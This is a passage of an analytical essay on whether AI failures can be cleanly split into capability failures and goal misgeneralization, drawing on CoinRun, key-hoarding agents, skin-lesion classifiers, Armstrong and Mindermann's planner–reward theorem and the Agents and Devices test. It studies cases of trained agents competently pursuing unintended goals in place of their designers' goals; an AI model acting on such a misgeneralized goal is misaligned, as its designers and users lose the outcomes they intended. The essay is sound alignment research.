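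Some runs went much worse. The game displays the keys an agent is carrying in the top right corner of the screen, and in these runs the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them, leaving chests unopened. This lowered its reward, but it was also an incompetent way to pursue keys, since the agent already had them. "Key" has split again, into keys in the maze and pictures of keys. If the behavioural goal is to collect keys, a single run can start as a goal failure and end as a capability failure.

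The planning description of the hoarding seems at least as good as the goal description. Neither follows from the number of keys the agent collected.

### Good at rulers, bad at tumours

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, discusses a medical example that is even harder to classify. A system trained on photographs of skin lesions can learn to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign of a malignant tumour, because the two occur together in its training data. Hadshar points out that the system is competent in one sense, since it has learned to call tumours with rulers malignant, but will fail to predict actual malignancy on more diverse images. Whether it lacks a skill or has the wrong goal depends on which of these tasks the observer has in mind.

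Skin markings can mislead a classifier in the same way as rulers. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a classifier meant to tell harmless moles from melanomas. When the skin beside them was marked, it classed several harmless moles as more dangerous, and its specificity, the share of harmless moles it got right, fell significantly. A marking misleads a classifier only if it appears with one diagnosis more often than the other. The paper's own study still included images with surgical markings. All its lesions needed removal and none was benign, so the researchers thought the markings were probably less of a problem.

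Researchers do not agree on a label for such cases. Ramanauskas and Şimşek list the ruler among image-classification failures that one can interpret as goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues say that the two kinds of failure are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples. Hadshar accepts that they are distinct in the abstract, but thinks that in real settings a wrong goal may often produce a capability failure. Victoria Krakovna, a co-author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, also told Hadshar in an interview that the two can be hard to tell apart.

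Capability failure and goal failure are hard to tell apart in a classifier because it only returns an answer for each image, and the errors that would indicate a wrong goal are the same ones that would indicate a lack of skill. An agent in CoinRun, by contrast, can show skill by jumping, dodging and climbing, whichever way it is heading. Of all the cases here, the classifier fits the argument best.

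Hadshar infers that developers are unlikely to deploy systems with badly misgeneralized goals if those systems also perform poorly. The inference holds only if someone tests the system on images where the features separate. If every malignant lesion in the test set also has a ruler beside it, the classifier will pass.

### One run in two vocabularies

CoinRun is a harder test because we can see the agent's skills. In one possible run, the agent avoids the monsters, passes the coin and stays at the right-hand wall until time runs out. One observer describes this run using the terms "coin" and "end of the level", while another divides the task into locating the coin and travelling to it.

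| Event | "Coin" and "end of the level" | "Locating" and "travelling" |
|---|---|---|
| The agent avoids the monsters | It keeps its abilities | It travels well |
| It passes the coin | It ignores the coin | It fails to locate the coin |
| It runs to the right-hand wall | It achieves its own goal | It travels to where coins used to be |
| It stays there until time runs out | It has nothing left to achieve | It is still in the wrong place |
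| Label | Goal failure | Capability failure |

The two observers agree about every movement on the screen and about the intended goal, which is to get the coin. They label the failure differently only because they use different vocabularies to describe what happened.

Two people who know these systems well thought the case was clearer. In a comment on the 2021 post, Rohin Shah, lead author on *Goal Misgeneralization*, called it particularly clear that the agent's capabilities were robust and its objective was not. Jacob Hilton, who had studied the inner workings of a CoinRun agent, had "no doubt" that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level.

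Langosco and colleagues have evidence against the description of an agent travelling to where coins used to be. They changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. An agent heading for the coin's usual place should have stopped there or come back, but theirs carried on through the wall all 114 times it reached the wall.

It does not count against every description in terms of skill. An agent that can recognise a coin only when there is a wall beside it, and that moves right whenever it recognises nothing, would also miss the coin and go through the wall. Further tests might exclude this description too, but they would do so by comparing particular descriptions with particular runs. We therefore have less freedom in choosing a vocabulary than the table suggests, but we still have some.

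### A wrong goal behind a correct guess

In Armstrong's example of rubes and bleggs, the AI whose scoring rule has the wrong sign on red still gives the right verdict on an object that it sees only by its colour. It fills in the other features from its model of the world, Q, so the score it expects for a red object in poor light is

P(cube | red) + 0.5·P(smooth | red) + 0.5·P(dark | red) − 1

As long as the pattern from training holds in Q, all three probabilities and the score are 1, as for any rube. For an object that it sees only as blue, the probabilities and the score are 0, which is correct for a blegg.

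Suppose colour becomes a less reliable guide and the AI learns this. If each of the three probabilities falls to p, the expected score of a red object is 2p − 1. An AI that calls an object a rube when its score is above one half will stop calling the red object a rube once p drops below 0.75. At p = 0.5, the red object scores 0, the same as a blegg.

A designer who wanted red objects would notice nothing wrong as long as the AI kept assuming that red things were cubes. The goal error would appear only when that assumption failed and the AI recognised this, so better knowledge of the world would make its behaviour worse.

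The diagnosis also depends on the intended goal. Suppose the object in poor light is a red egg, and the AI, still relying on the old pattern, calls it a rube. If the designer wanted red things, the verdict is correct, although the AI reached it through a false inference and a wrong weight. If the designer wanted cubes, the verdict is wrong because the AI misjudged the shape, which looks like a capability failure.

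This example supports the argument less than it first seems to. It confirms that several different errors can lie behind one verdict. But Armstrong calculates the expected score from two separate things, the probabilities in Q and the weights in the reward function. His formalism can therefore represent a mistake about what red objects are like separately from a mistake about what red is worth. These are different mistakes, even if both start from features that coincided in training. The difference is easy to see here because Armstrong stipulated the probabilities and weights himself. Someone who saw only the AI's verdicts would have to infer them.

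### Dependence on vocabulary and dependence on the intended goal

In these cases, the label depends on the observer in two ways, and only one of them helps the argument. In the maze with the gem and the red line, everyone can agree to describe the objects by colour and shape, and the agent's path is on record. The only open question is what the designers wanted. The agent failed if they wanted lines and succeeded if they wanted yellow things.

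This dependence is part of the definition of a goal failure. Whether a courier has delivered a parcel to the wrong house also depends on the address the sender had in mind, but nobody concludes that wrong deliveries are a matter of description. A designer can remove the uncertainty by writing down beforehand which object should count. The 89% result shows that a training reward can leave the goal open, but it gives no reason to think that a goal failure is a failure of skill.

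The CoinRun table is a stronger case for the argument, because the intended goal is the same in both columns. The ruler example is also stronger, because everybody wants the classifier to detect malignancy. We couldn't determine from any statement of intentions whether a classifier that has learned to look for rulers has the wrong goal or is bad at finding tumours.

The simplified maze of Ramanauskas and Şimşek shows that a measure of competence can avoid depending on the intended goal while still depending on vocabulary. Their measure counts the steps the agent takes to reach either object, so the result is the same whichever object the designers intended. But it assumes that the agent is heading for one of those two objects. An agent that ran skilfully to the top left corner and stayed there would look incompetent, because the measure doesn't count reaching a corner as success.

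### A shared source and different failures

If premises 1 to 4 are true, capability failures and goal failures can both begin with features that coincided in training. But the conclusion also requires the two kinds of failure to be alike in nearly every other respect, which does not follow from the premises.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. The line is visible in all three colour grids, and they again changed only the seed, so every agent trained on the same ambiguous task. Agent-439 remained highly competent and was the only one of the 512 to strongly prefer a white gem to a yellow line. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when it had to choose between two lines that each appeared in a single grid, and it had trouble reaching any object at all. These two failures look different even on a measure that doesn't depend on which object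 the designers wanted.

Premise 4 has its own problem. It describes the failing system as following some extension of the old concept. If any rule counts as an extension, however contrived, this is true of every system, even one that walks into a wall for the whole episode, because we could always write a rule that fits both the training cases and those exact movements. The premise would then be true but explain nothing. If we allow only natural extensions, as Armstrong does, the premise does not cover the many aimless failures that follow no such extension. Failures would then fall into two groups again, those in which the system follows some simple alternative rule and those in which it follows none.

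That division is close to the original one, but it classifies some cases differently. The tumour classifier follows a simple alternative rule, so it would be grouped with the CoinRun agent, although many people would say it just isn't good at detecting tumours. And since the standard of naturalness depends on the available features, observers with different vocabularies could still disagree about borderline cases.

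Some capability failures may involve no splitting. For example, some of the search-based robots in the comments on *2-D Robustness* fail only because they cannot find a good plan. Skills use concepts (premise 2), but they also use computation, and a shortage of computation is not an ambiguity.

Langosco and colleagues defend goal misgeneralization as a natural category because it has distinct causes and poses distinct problems. The argument that both failures are the same kind of ambiguity weakens their claim about causes. One of the two conditions they consider necessary for goal misgeneralization is that some proxy is correlated with the intended objective in training but not later. That is feature splitting, and the same kind of split can produce a failure of skill. Their other condition is that the training environment is varied enough for the agent to learn robust capabilities. Without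 that variety, they say, agents tend to memorise sequences of actions that fail in new situations. The ambiguity between the coin and the end of the level helps to explain why the CoinRun agent passes the coin, but its ability to get past monsters and lava on new levels depends on the variety of its training levels.

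## Why behaviour alone does not separate skill from goal

Feature splitting makes it hard to predict what a system will do in untested situations. Suppose an observer avoids this problem by watching a CoinRun agent in every possible level, with the coin in every possible place, until they can predict all its moves. They may still be unable to tell whether the agent has the wrong goal or is bad at achieving the right one.

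Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a theorem that explains why behaviour alone does not separate skill from goal. They were writing about people, but the theorem does not require the behaviour to be human. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour, and they usually assume that the person acts optimally, apart from perhaps some random mistakes. But people also make systematic ones, so a general method would have to infer both what a person wants and how well they pursue it.

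### One policy, many planners

Armstrong and Mindermann describe behaviour by a policy π, which picks an action in each state. A reward function R gives each combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1. Between the two they place a *planner*, p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, irrationality and bias. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy if

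p(R) = π

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies this equation. The proof is to choose the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour therefore does not restrict the reward function, and it restricts the planner only slightly, to those that can produce π for some reward function.

If we take R to be the intended goal in CoinRun, the theorem guarantees a planner that turns "get the coin" into running to the right-hand wall. Every goal failure can therefore also be described as an agent pursuing the right goal in an odd way. Capability failures can likewise be described as goal failures, because for any policy π we can define a reward function R_π that gives 1 for whatever action the policy takes and 0 for any other. Under this definition, an agent that falls into every pit perfectly maximises its R_π.

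Armstrong and Mindermann describe three *degenerate* pairs, which fit the policy but explain nothing about it, and use R_π to build two of them. The table first lists two descriptions of the CoinRun agent that a person might seriously propose, then applies the degenerate pairs to the same agent.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finds good routes | 1 for reaching the end of the level | It is skilled and has the wrong goal |
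| Finds good routes, but recognises a coin only beside a wall | 1 for getting the coin | It has the right goal and lacks a skill |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π | It is fully rational and wants to do exactly what it does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π | It is fully anti-rational and dislikes everything it does |
| Indifferent: returns π for any reward function | 0 everywhere | It wants nothing and acts anyway |

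All five pairs can produce the same moves in every level. The anti-greedy pair can do so because its two reversals cancel. Its agent always picks the action it likes least and dislikes only the actions the policy takes, so it follows the policy.

This matters for a machine that tries to help someone by inferring their goals. The *regret* of a policy is the highest expected total reward that any policy could achieve minus the expected total reward of the policy in question. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues, on agents that receive corrupted reward signals, to show that whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. Watching the person cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with what the person does.

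### An ambiguity that more observation cannot remove

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer has perfect knowledge of the policy and the environment. Their problem therefore differs from feature splitting, where at least part of the uncertainty is about what the system would do. In the maze with the yellow gem and the red line, one more run can show which object the agent takes. An observer who already knows the whole policy learns nothing from another run, and all five pairs in the table still fit that policy.

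Armstrong and Mindermann place the problem within Amin and Singh's classification of the reasons why behaviour may fail to identify a reward function. One reason is that doubling all rewards, or adding a constant to them, does not change which behaviour is best. This is harmless because the order of preference stays the same. Another reason is that two different reward functions may recommend the same behaviour in the situations observed so far. Watching an optimal agent in enough different environments removes this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann add the case of an agent that may not be optimal, where watching it in many environments need not help.

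Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to the ambiguity that more environments would remove, since "get the coin" and "reach the end" lead to different behaviour only in the test levels. Moving the coin in CoinRun therefore rules out a competent agent whose goal is the coin and which can recognise it anywhere. But it does not distinguish a competent agent with a different goal from a less competent one whose goal is the coin.

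### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

An observer might reply that most of these pairs are silly, and that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann devote most of their paper to this reply. They measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object.

Anyone who has a compatible pair can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes very little extra code. From the policy, a little more code builds any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy one, the program writes a 1 beside each action the policy takes and adds an instruction to choose the highest number. If c is the most that these steps can add, then for every compatible pair (p, R)

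K(greedy, R_π) ≤ K(p, R) + c

and the same holds for the other two degenerate pairs. So even if the sensible pair is the simplest of all, the degenerate ones are at most c longer.

The size of c depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is written as a single symbol and all its rivals have enormously long descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring c to be small, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

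Reversing both halves of the sensible pair, (p, R), causes a similar problem. The pair (−p, −R), where −p treats every reward function as its opposite, produces the same policy, but a helper that settled on −R would work against everything the person wanted. The reversed pair needs only a couple of extra instructions, so a strict preference for short programs would favour (p, R) by only a few bits. More observations would not increase that lead, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

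The remaining step is to show that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so that a preference for simplicity would reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but label it a conjecture. Their main example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. The sensible pair must specify how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail; under the greedy pair, for example, the person never makes a mistake.

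This argument has a gap. Human behaviour is complicated, so a sensible pair may be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. To close the gap, someone would have to show that a much shorter program produces the same behaviour without separating wants from methods. Armstrong and Mindermann offer indirect evidence, including that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple recipe for extracting preferences from behaviour. But they might have failed just because the recipe is hard to find.

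The conjecture looks doubtful for simple artificial agents. A program that takes the shortest path to a given square has a short planner and a short reward function, and it is hard to see how a much shorter program could make the same moves. The sensible pair may well be the simplest in this case. But the theorem and the inequality still apply, so simplicity would favour the sensible pair only by a narrow margin.

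### Assumptions about rationality

People routinely judge one another's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which they did not get from observation alone. These might concern which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

The need for them shows up in the probability of seeing a policy given a reward function:

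P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, so it can't be computed without P(p), the probability of each planner. A common choice is to assume noisy rationality, which means the agent is more likely to take more valuable actions. This makes the problem solvable, but it can give the wrong answer if the agent repeats the same mistake, because repeated mistakes look like evidence of a preference.

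In the CoinRun case, most observers seem to assume that an agent which jumps gaps and dodges monsters is also good at finding whatever it is looking for. This assumption supports the first row of the table over the second. It is reasonable for a person, who can usually spot a coin at least as easily as dodge a monster, but less safe for a small neural network that has never seen a coin away from a wall.

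Armstrong and Mindermann also give reasons to expect disagreement. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choice in a well-known betting puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that a split into planner and reward contains information about the person who made it, including their culture and personality. In this sense, the label on a failure depends on the observer, even if two observers use the same features and agree about the intended goal.

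They hope that a few weak assumptions and enough data would let a machine infer the rest.

### A goal that no system can fail

In June 2021 Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco, who both worked on the CoinRun experiments, described how definitions can remove the distinction between capability failure and goal failure. One formal definition at the time said that a system's behavioural goal was the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its behaviour. A system's capabilities generalized if it kept doing well by that goal in new situations.

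If we recover a system's goal by assuming that its behaviour is optimal, the result is likely to be just a restatement of its policy, much like R_π. Every system achieves such a goal perfectly, so no system can have a capability failure. A robot that falls over on ice, for example, would be assigned the goal of falling in exactly that way. Its designers intended a different goal, so this method would treat the robot, like every other incompetent system, as also having a goal other than the intended one.

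*Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 report on mesa-optimisers, concedes that even a bottle cap has a behavioural goal in this sense, which is to behave like a bottle cap. It treats such a goal as neither interesting nor useful to know.

Measuring competence against the intended goal instead does not separate the two either, because every capability failure is then also a goal failure. As before, an incompetent system's behaviour is optimal for some goal its designers did not intend.

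Koch and Langosco considered a recovery method that corrects for the system's biases. The recovered goal would be closer to what the system is trying to do, and the system could fail at it. But someone has to decide what counts as a bias and what counts as a strange preference, and that decision requires the normative assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Defining the goal from a limited set of observations, such as behaviour in training, does not help either, because many goals fit those observations but imply different behaviour elsewhere. Someone who knew what the system would do in every situation would already know whether it was safe, and would not need to ask about its goal.

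They concluded that failures lie on a spectrum from incapable behaviour to capable behaviour with the wrong aim, with no sharp boundary, but they thought the two ends different enough to deserve separate names. Their argument is strong against any definition that gives a system a goal merely because its behaviour is optimal for something, since all behaviour is. It does not rule out a definition under which some systems have no goal worth mentioning.

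### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues (2022) adopted a definition of this kind as their formal test. It comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which aimed to calculate the probability that a system is an agent from its behaviour alone. The paper defines an agent as something best described by what it optimises, and a device as something best described by a direct rule from inputs to outputs.

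Orseau and colleagues borrow their informal examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path more easily than the idea that the stone wants to reach the ground, which would leave us to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "keep the room near this temperature" and "if it is too cold, start heating" are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues add the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network reacts to each position without searching ahead, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a mechanical one, which would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

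Langosco and colleagues turn this into two probability distributions over trajectories. A trajectory, τ, is a record of what the system did in one run. The agent mixture averages over possible reward functions R, and the device mixture averages over possible rules d:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The weights η are prior probabilities, which measure how plausible each goal or rule is before anyone has seen the run. Under their Definition 2.1, a policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test environment is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) holds on average for the trajectories it produces there. If the reward is low and the inequality fails, the policy did badly without acting like an agent. The same calculation gives each candidate goal R a probability proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

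Calculating p_agt(τ | R) requires an assumption about rationality, because one must specify how an agent with goal R would behave. In the experiments, the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the calculation averages over every value of ε from 0 to 1. This assumption is lenient, since values near 1 describe an agent that almost always avoids the best action. In a world with two possible actions, one of them best at each step, the formula would give a system that always flees a goal the same score as one that always approaches it. With four actions, the fleeing system scores lower because its probability is spread over three wrong moves. The problem of the anti-rational agent therefore remains in a mild form, though counting how often the system takes a best action would expose such an agent.

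### Four kinds of path through a grid

Laurent Orseau ran the test for Langosco and colleagues in a 20-by-20 grid where a system could move up, down, left or right. Each accessible square was a possible goal, and all had the same prior probability. A device could see only the kind of square in front of it, in the direction of its last move.

The trajectories came from four procedures. In the training-like case, the system takes the shortest path to a goal that is always in the same place. In the goal failure, the real goal has moved and the system takes the shortest path to the old place. In the robust case, the system takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is. The capability failure imitates a policy that has memorised one route from a fixed start. If it starts somewhere else, the policy moves at random for 50 steps unless it crosses the memorised route, which it then follows.

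| Trajectory | −log p_agt(τ) | −log p_dev(τ) | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-like | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal failure | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number in the middle columns means the mixture predicts the trajectory better. The probabilities assume that agents and devices were equally likely beforehand. The results agree with the intended labels because the goal failure looks like the work of an agent and the capability failure does not.

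The verdict on the goal failure is much stronger than the verdict on the capability failure. For the goal failure, the gap of 15.9 means that the trajectory is about eight million times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. An observer would need a very strong prior belief in devices to disagree. For the capability failure, the odds are only about 14 to 1 in favour of a device.

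The device mixture does not explain the random path well either. Its score is almost exactly what guessing each of 50 moves with probability ¼ gives, which is −log(4⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 69.3 in natural logarithms. The path counts as a device's because the agent mixture does slightly worse than guessing.

These are also easy cases, since the researchers built the goal failure from shortest paths and the capability failure from random moves. The definition had to classify them correctly, and it does. The grid contains nothing like the key-hoarding agent in Keys and Chests, whose behaviour was purposeful under one description and badly planned under another. A system that walked straight into a dead end and stayed there would fit a goal on the list, because the dead end is a square like any other. Whether the test would then classify it as an agent depends on how well some device fits the same run. Langosco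 and colleagues counted getting stuck in CoinRun as a capability failure.

### What one more goal would cost

The second verdict depends a good deal on the choice of single squares as goals. The following calculation, which is not from either paper, illustrates how much. It assumes a run of exactly 50 moves and uses natural logarithms throughout.

Suppose we add the goal "make exactly these 50 moves" to the list, using the moves from the failed run. No reward for reaching a square could express this goal, but Orseau and colleagues allow a reward to depend on everything that has happened so far. Under the added goal, each move in the failed run is the only best move at that point. Their formula, which averages over all error rates ε, so gives a run of T such moves the probability 1/(T + 1). For 50 moves this is 1/51, and −log(1/51) ≈ 3.9.

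If the new goal has prior probability w, it adds w/51 to the agent mixture. To overtake the device mixture it needs

−log w + 3.9 < 69

so −log w must be below about 65. In bits, which use logarithms to base 2, that is about 94. The added goal would therefore reverse the verdict if its prior probability were above roughly 5 × 10⁻²⁹.

That requirement is very easy to meet. If we add the new goal to the list with the same weight as each of the roughly 400 squares, −log w is only about 6, the agent mixture's score falls from 72 to about 10, and the random walker is classified as an agent with near certainty.

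An observer who honestly penalises each goal for the length of its description will usually still call the system a device. Each move is one of four, so it takes 2 bits to record, and 50 random moves take 100 bits, which is 6 bits over the limit. Random moves have no pattern that would reliably allow a shorter list.

A system that replayed its memorised route from the wrong starting point would be harder to classify. An observer who already had a name for that route could write the goal as "repeat the training route" in far fewer than 94 bits, but could describe a device that repeats the route just as briefly. An agent that wants to make certain moves and a device that makes them would then be nearly tied as explanations. These are the greedy and indifferent pairs again, and no further behaviour would separate them.

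Orseau and colleagues met a similar problem. One variant of their method penalises devices for the computing time they use but doesn't penalise agents for planning. They noted that everything might then look like an agent, and suggested doubling the penalty on the length of a goal's description to compensate. With that correction, our added goal would have to fit into 47 bits. The correction is sensible, but they chose it to get reasonable verdicts, not because an observation of the system required it.

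Langosco and colleagues say that the definition has practical limits. A useful prior over goals is generally hard to find, and the sums soon become too large to compute in complex environments. They applied the definition only in the grid.

### How far the verdict depends on the observer

Orseau and colleagues call the question of whether a system is an agent "observer-relative", because the answer depends on what the observer knows beforehand and how efficiently they can use each kind of explanation. Later writers have gone further. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) locates the dependence earlier, in choices an observer makes before comparing any models, such as where to draw the boundary between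 the system and its surroundings and which variables to use in a causal description. In some cases, one plausible set of variables reveals an agent and another does not.

In the grid experiment, the researchers specified in advance which object was the system and which four actions it had, so both choices are easy to miss. The observer still has some freedom after that, but the goal failure would count as an agent's failure under any prior that did not favour devices over agents by millions to one. So a measure of fit can depend on the observer's model and still give nearly everyone the same answer in clear cases.

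*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises a different objection. It argues that if we infer agency only from outward behaviour, behaviour becomes the definition of agency, and two systems that work in quite different ways will get the same label. The paper proposes starting from the mechanisms that generate the behaviour. This is no objection to using "goal" purely to predict what a system will do, but it matters more if we want to know whether a failure came from what the system aims at or from how it pursues that aim.

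### A planner that cannot search far enough

The comments under *2-D Robustness* on the AI Alignment Forum deal with the same difficulty. In the earliest one, William_S proposed a way to measure capability separately from alignment. One would infer a reward function from the system's behaviour in new situations, then train a fresh system until it does equally well by that reward function. The more training steps the fresh system needs, the more capable the original is taken to be.

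The measure was meant to rely less on human judgement, but choosing the inferred reward function still requires it. If the method recovers R_π, the new system must copy the old one move by move. A policy of arbitrary moves would be slow to copy, so it would count as highly capable.

A reader asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also a goal failure, and a commenter answered with robots that plan by search. The commenter was probably Lawrence Chan, since he said he had worked on *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* (Jain, Chan and colleagues, 2021) and that his PhD advisor was Anca Dragan, another of the paper's four authors.

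In model predictive control, a robot plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action of its plan and then plans again. Its goal is a cost function, which is like a reward function except that lower is better. The project's page at UC Berkeley lists several weaknesses of such planners. They search only near their current plan, so they can miss a much better one. They do not account for later replanning. They also use an approximate model of how things move, and its errors build up. Jain and colleagues found that they could address these problems by giving the planner a substitute cost function, C′, while still judging the result by the true one, C.

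This is an unusually clear capability failure. The robot has exactly the cost function its designers intended, but it fails because of its search. Giving it a different cost function makes it perform better by the intended one. An observer who saw only the robot's movements and assumed that it planned perfectly would infer the wrong goal in both cases. They would conclude that the robot with the intended cost function had some other goal, and that the robot with the substitute had a goal closer to the intended one.

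The reader still asked why this was not a goal failure if one framed the objective as "maximize reward". Under that framing, any shortfall in reward counts as a goal failure, as in the collapse that Koch and Langosco described. The commenter had already granted, citing Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, that one can always move the fault "one step up" in this way, by deriving from the robot's behaviour a reward function different from the one it was given.

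The reader then asked why Mikulik's two axes of robustness are better than a single measure if nobody can divide a policy into a planner and a reward function. The commenter replied that Armstrong and Mindermann had shown only that observed behaviour is not enough to make this division without additional assumptions. In practice, he wrote, "we have additional information all the time", and he mentioned experiments with prompting and further training.

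He also argued for keeping the two axes because capability failures might go away as systems become larger, whereas alignment failures might get worse, so the label would help researchers decide what to work on. The exchange offers no data for this forecast. But the forecast does give the two labels different consequences, unlike the degenerate pairs, which all predict the same behaviour from the same policy.

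His reading of the theorem is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the full policy and nothing else. The designers of a planning robot also have its code, where the cost function and the search are separate, so they can improve the search without changing the cost function and see whether the robot does better.

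## What further observation can correct and what it cannot

Armstrong's formalism separates Q, the model's predictions, from R, the reward function, much as a planning robot's code separates its search from its cost function. Feature splitting can leave both Q and R undecided. If the system extends Q wrongly, it can later observe things in the new situation that its predictions made very unlikely, but if it extends R wrongly, it may never observe anything that counts against R. This asymmetry is the best defence the formalism can provide for the distinction between capability failure and goal failure.

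### A pit and a coin

Suppose every pit in the CoinRun training levels was narrow enough to jump. "Pit" and "pit that a jump can clear" would then be a single feature, as "coin" and "right-hand end" were. Suppose also that the test levels separate both pairs, with some pits too wide to jump and some coins in the middle of the level. (Langosco and colleagues moved only the coin. The wide pits are an addition for the sake of comparison.)

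The agent might extend its predictions to the wide pits in two ways. Under Q₁ a jump clears a wide pit nine times in ten, and under Q₂ one time in ten. Say the agent starts out treating these as equally likely, jumps three times and falls in each time. That result has a probability of 0.1³ under Q₁ and 0.9³ under Q₂, so the odds are now 729 to 1 in favour of Q₂. In general, for any observations D,

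P(Q₁ | D) / P(Q₂ | D) = [P(D | Q₁) / P(D | Q₂)] × [P(Q₁) / P(Q₂)]

The reward function also has two extensions. R₁ gives ten points for the coin, and R₂ gives ten points for reaching the end. Let D be everything the agent sees in the test levels except reward readings and instructions. Neither reward function affects where the coins lie or how the monsters move, so, given the agent's actions, P(D | R₁) = P(D | R₂). The odds between R₁ and R₂ therefore stay the same however many levels the agent sees.

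This suggests a test in which the system keeps observing the new situation, without reward readings or instructions, until its predictions are as good as they can be, and gets all the computing time it needs to plan. The original failure was a capability failure if the system would then do what its designers wanted, and a goal failure if it would competently do something else. The test includes computing time because a robot whose search can't find a good plan may already have all the information that observation could provide.

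With further observation, an agent that misjudged the wide pits would stop trying to jump them, but one trying to reach the right-hand wall would still run past the coin, even if it could predict every pixel of the level.

The CoinRun test levels do contain one clue. In training, touching the coin ended the level, and this always happened at the wall. In the test, the agent reaches the wall and the level continues, so an agent that learned from experience could discover that the coin ends the level, not the wall. It would still need a reason to want the level to end, such as an assumption that designers end a level when the agent has done what they wanted. That is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and the agent could not learn it by watching more levels.

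Shah and colleagues invented an example with a reward function simple enough to write down. An assistant learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3. She made two recorded choices, and in one she took a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. Her weights give these flights scores of −10, −12 and −13. The assistant happens to learn the weights 1, −5 and 2, which give the same flights scores of 9, 1 and 3. Both sets of weights rank her chosen flight first, and they also agree about her other choice, but the assistant now books as though she liked expensive night flights.

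Reading every timetable in the world would correct any mistake the assistant had made about which flights exist, but it would not show the assistant anything wrong with its weights. If Alice chose just once between a cheap non-stop day flight and an expensive non-stop night flight, her choice would rule out those weights.

### Better predictions and worse outcomes

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a similar division to explain why the two failures need separate names. Its example is a policy that plans with two learned models. The transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), predicts the next state from the previous state and action, and the reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), predicts the reward in a state. At each step, an agent of this kind called PlaNet generates many possible action sequences, uses the transition model to predict where each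 one leads, adds up the rewards predicted by the reward model along the way, and refines its plan accordingly.

A better transition model would probably reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the policy would plan more competently towards the wrong goal, and goal failures could increase. Ngo and colleagues conclude that methods that usually help a system generalize may do nothing, or do harm, when its goal is wrong. For example, Armstrong's rube classifier with the backwards weight on red classifies worse once it learns that red things are not always cubes.

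The harm depends on how the wrong goal relates to the intended one. A CoinRun agent's skill at avoiding monsters probably brings it a few extra coins by accident, which slightly helps the designers. Skill does damage when pursuing the wrong goal works against the intended one.

The argument has a gap, because a reward model also makes predictions. If PlaNet kept receiving rewards and learning in the new situation, it could discover errors in its reward model just as it could in its transition model. The asymmetry therefore depends on which quantities the system still observes. The same qualification applies when Langosco and colleagues roughly equate goals with understanding the reward function, since an agent that still sees rewards can improve that understanding too. Without rewards, the agent can't learn from observation what score a situation deserves.

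### A partner that leads the wrong way

In the experiment with the coloured spheres, which Shah and colleagues call Cultural Transmission, the agent did keep receiving reward readings. They took the agent from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), by DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team. It has a memory, and in training its expert partner could disappear partway through an episode. It was also trained to predict where the partner was, but its reward came only from its own visits to the spheres, and was positive for the correct next sphere and negative for a wrong one. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and repeat it after the partner had gone. It could do the same with a human player.

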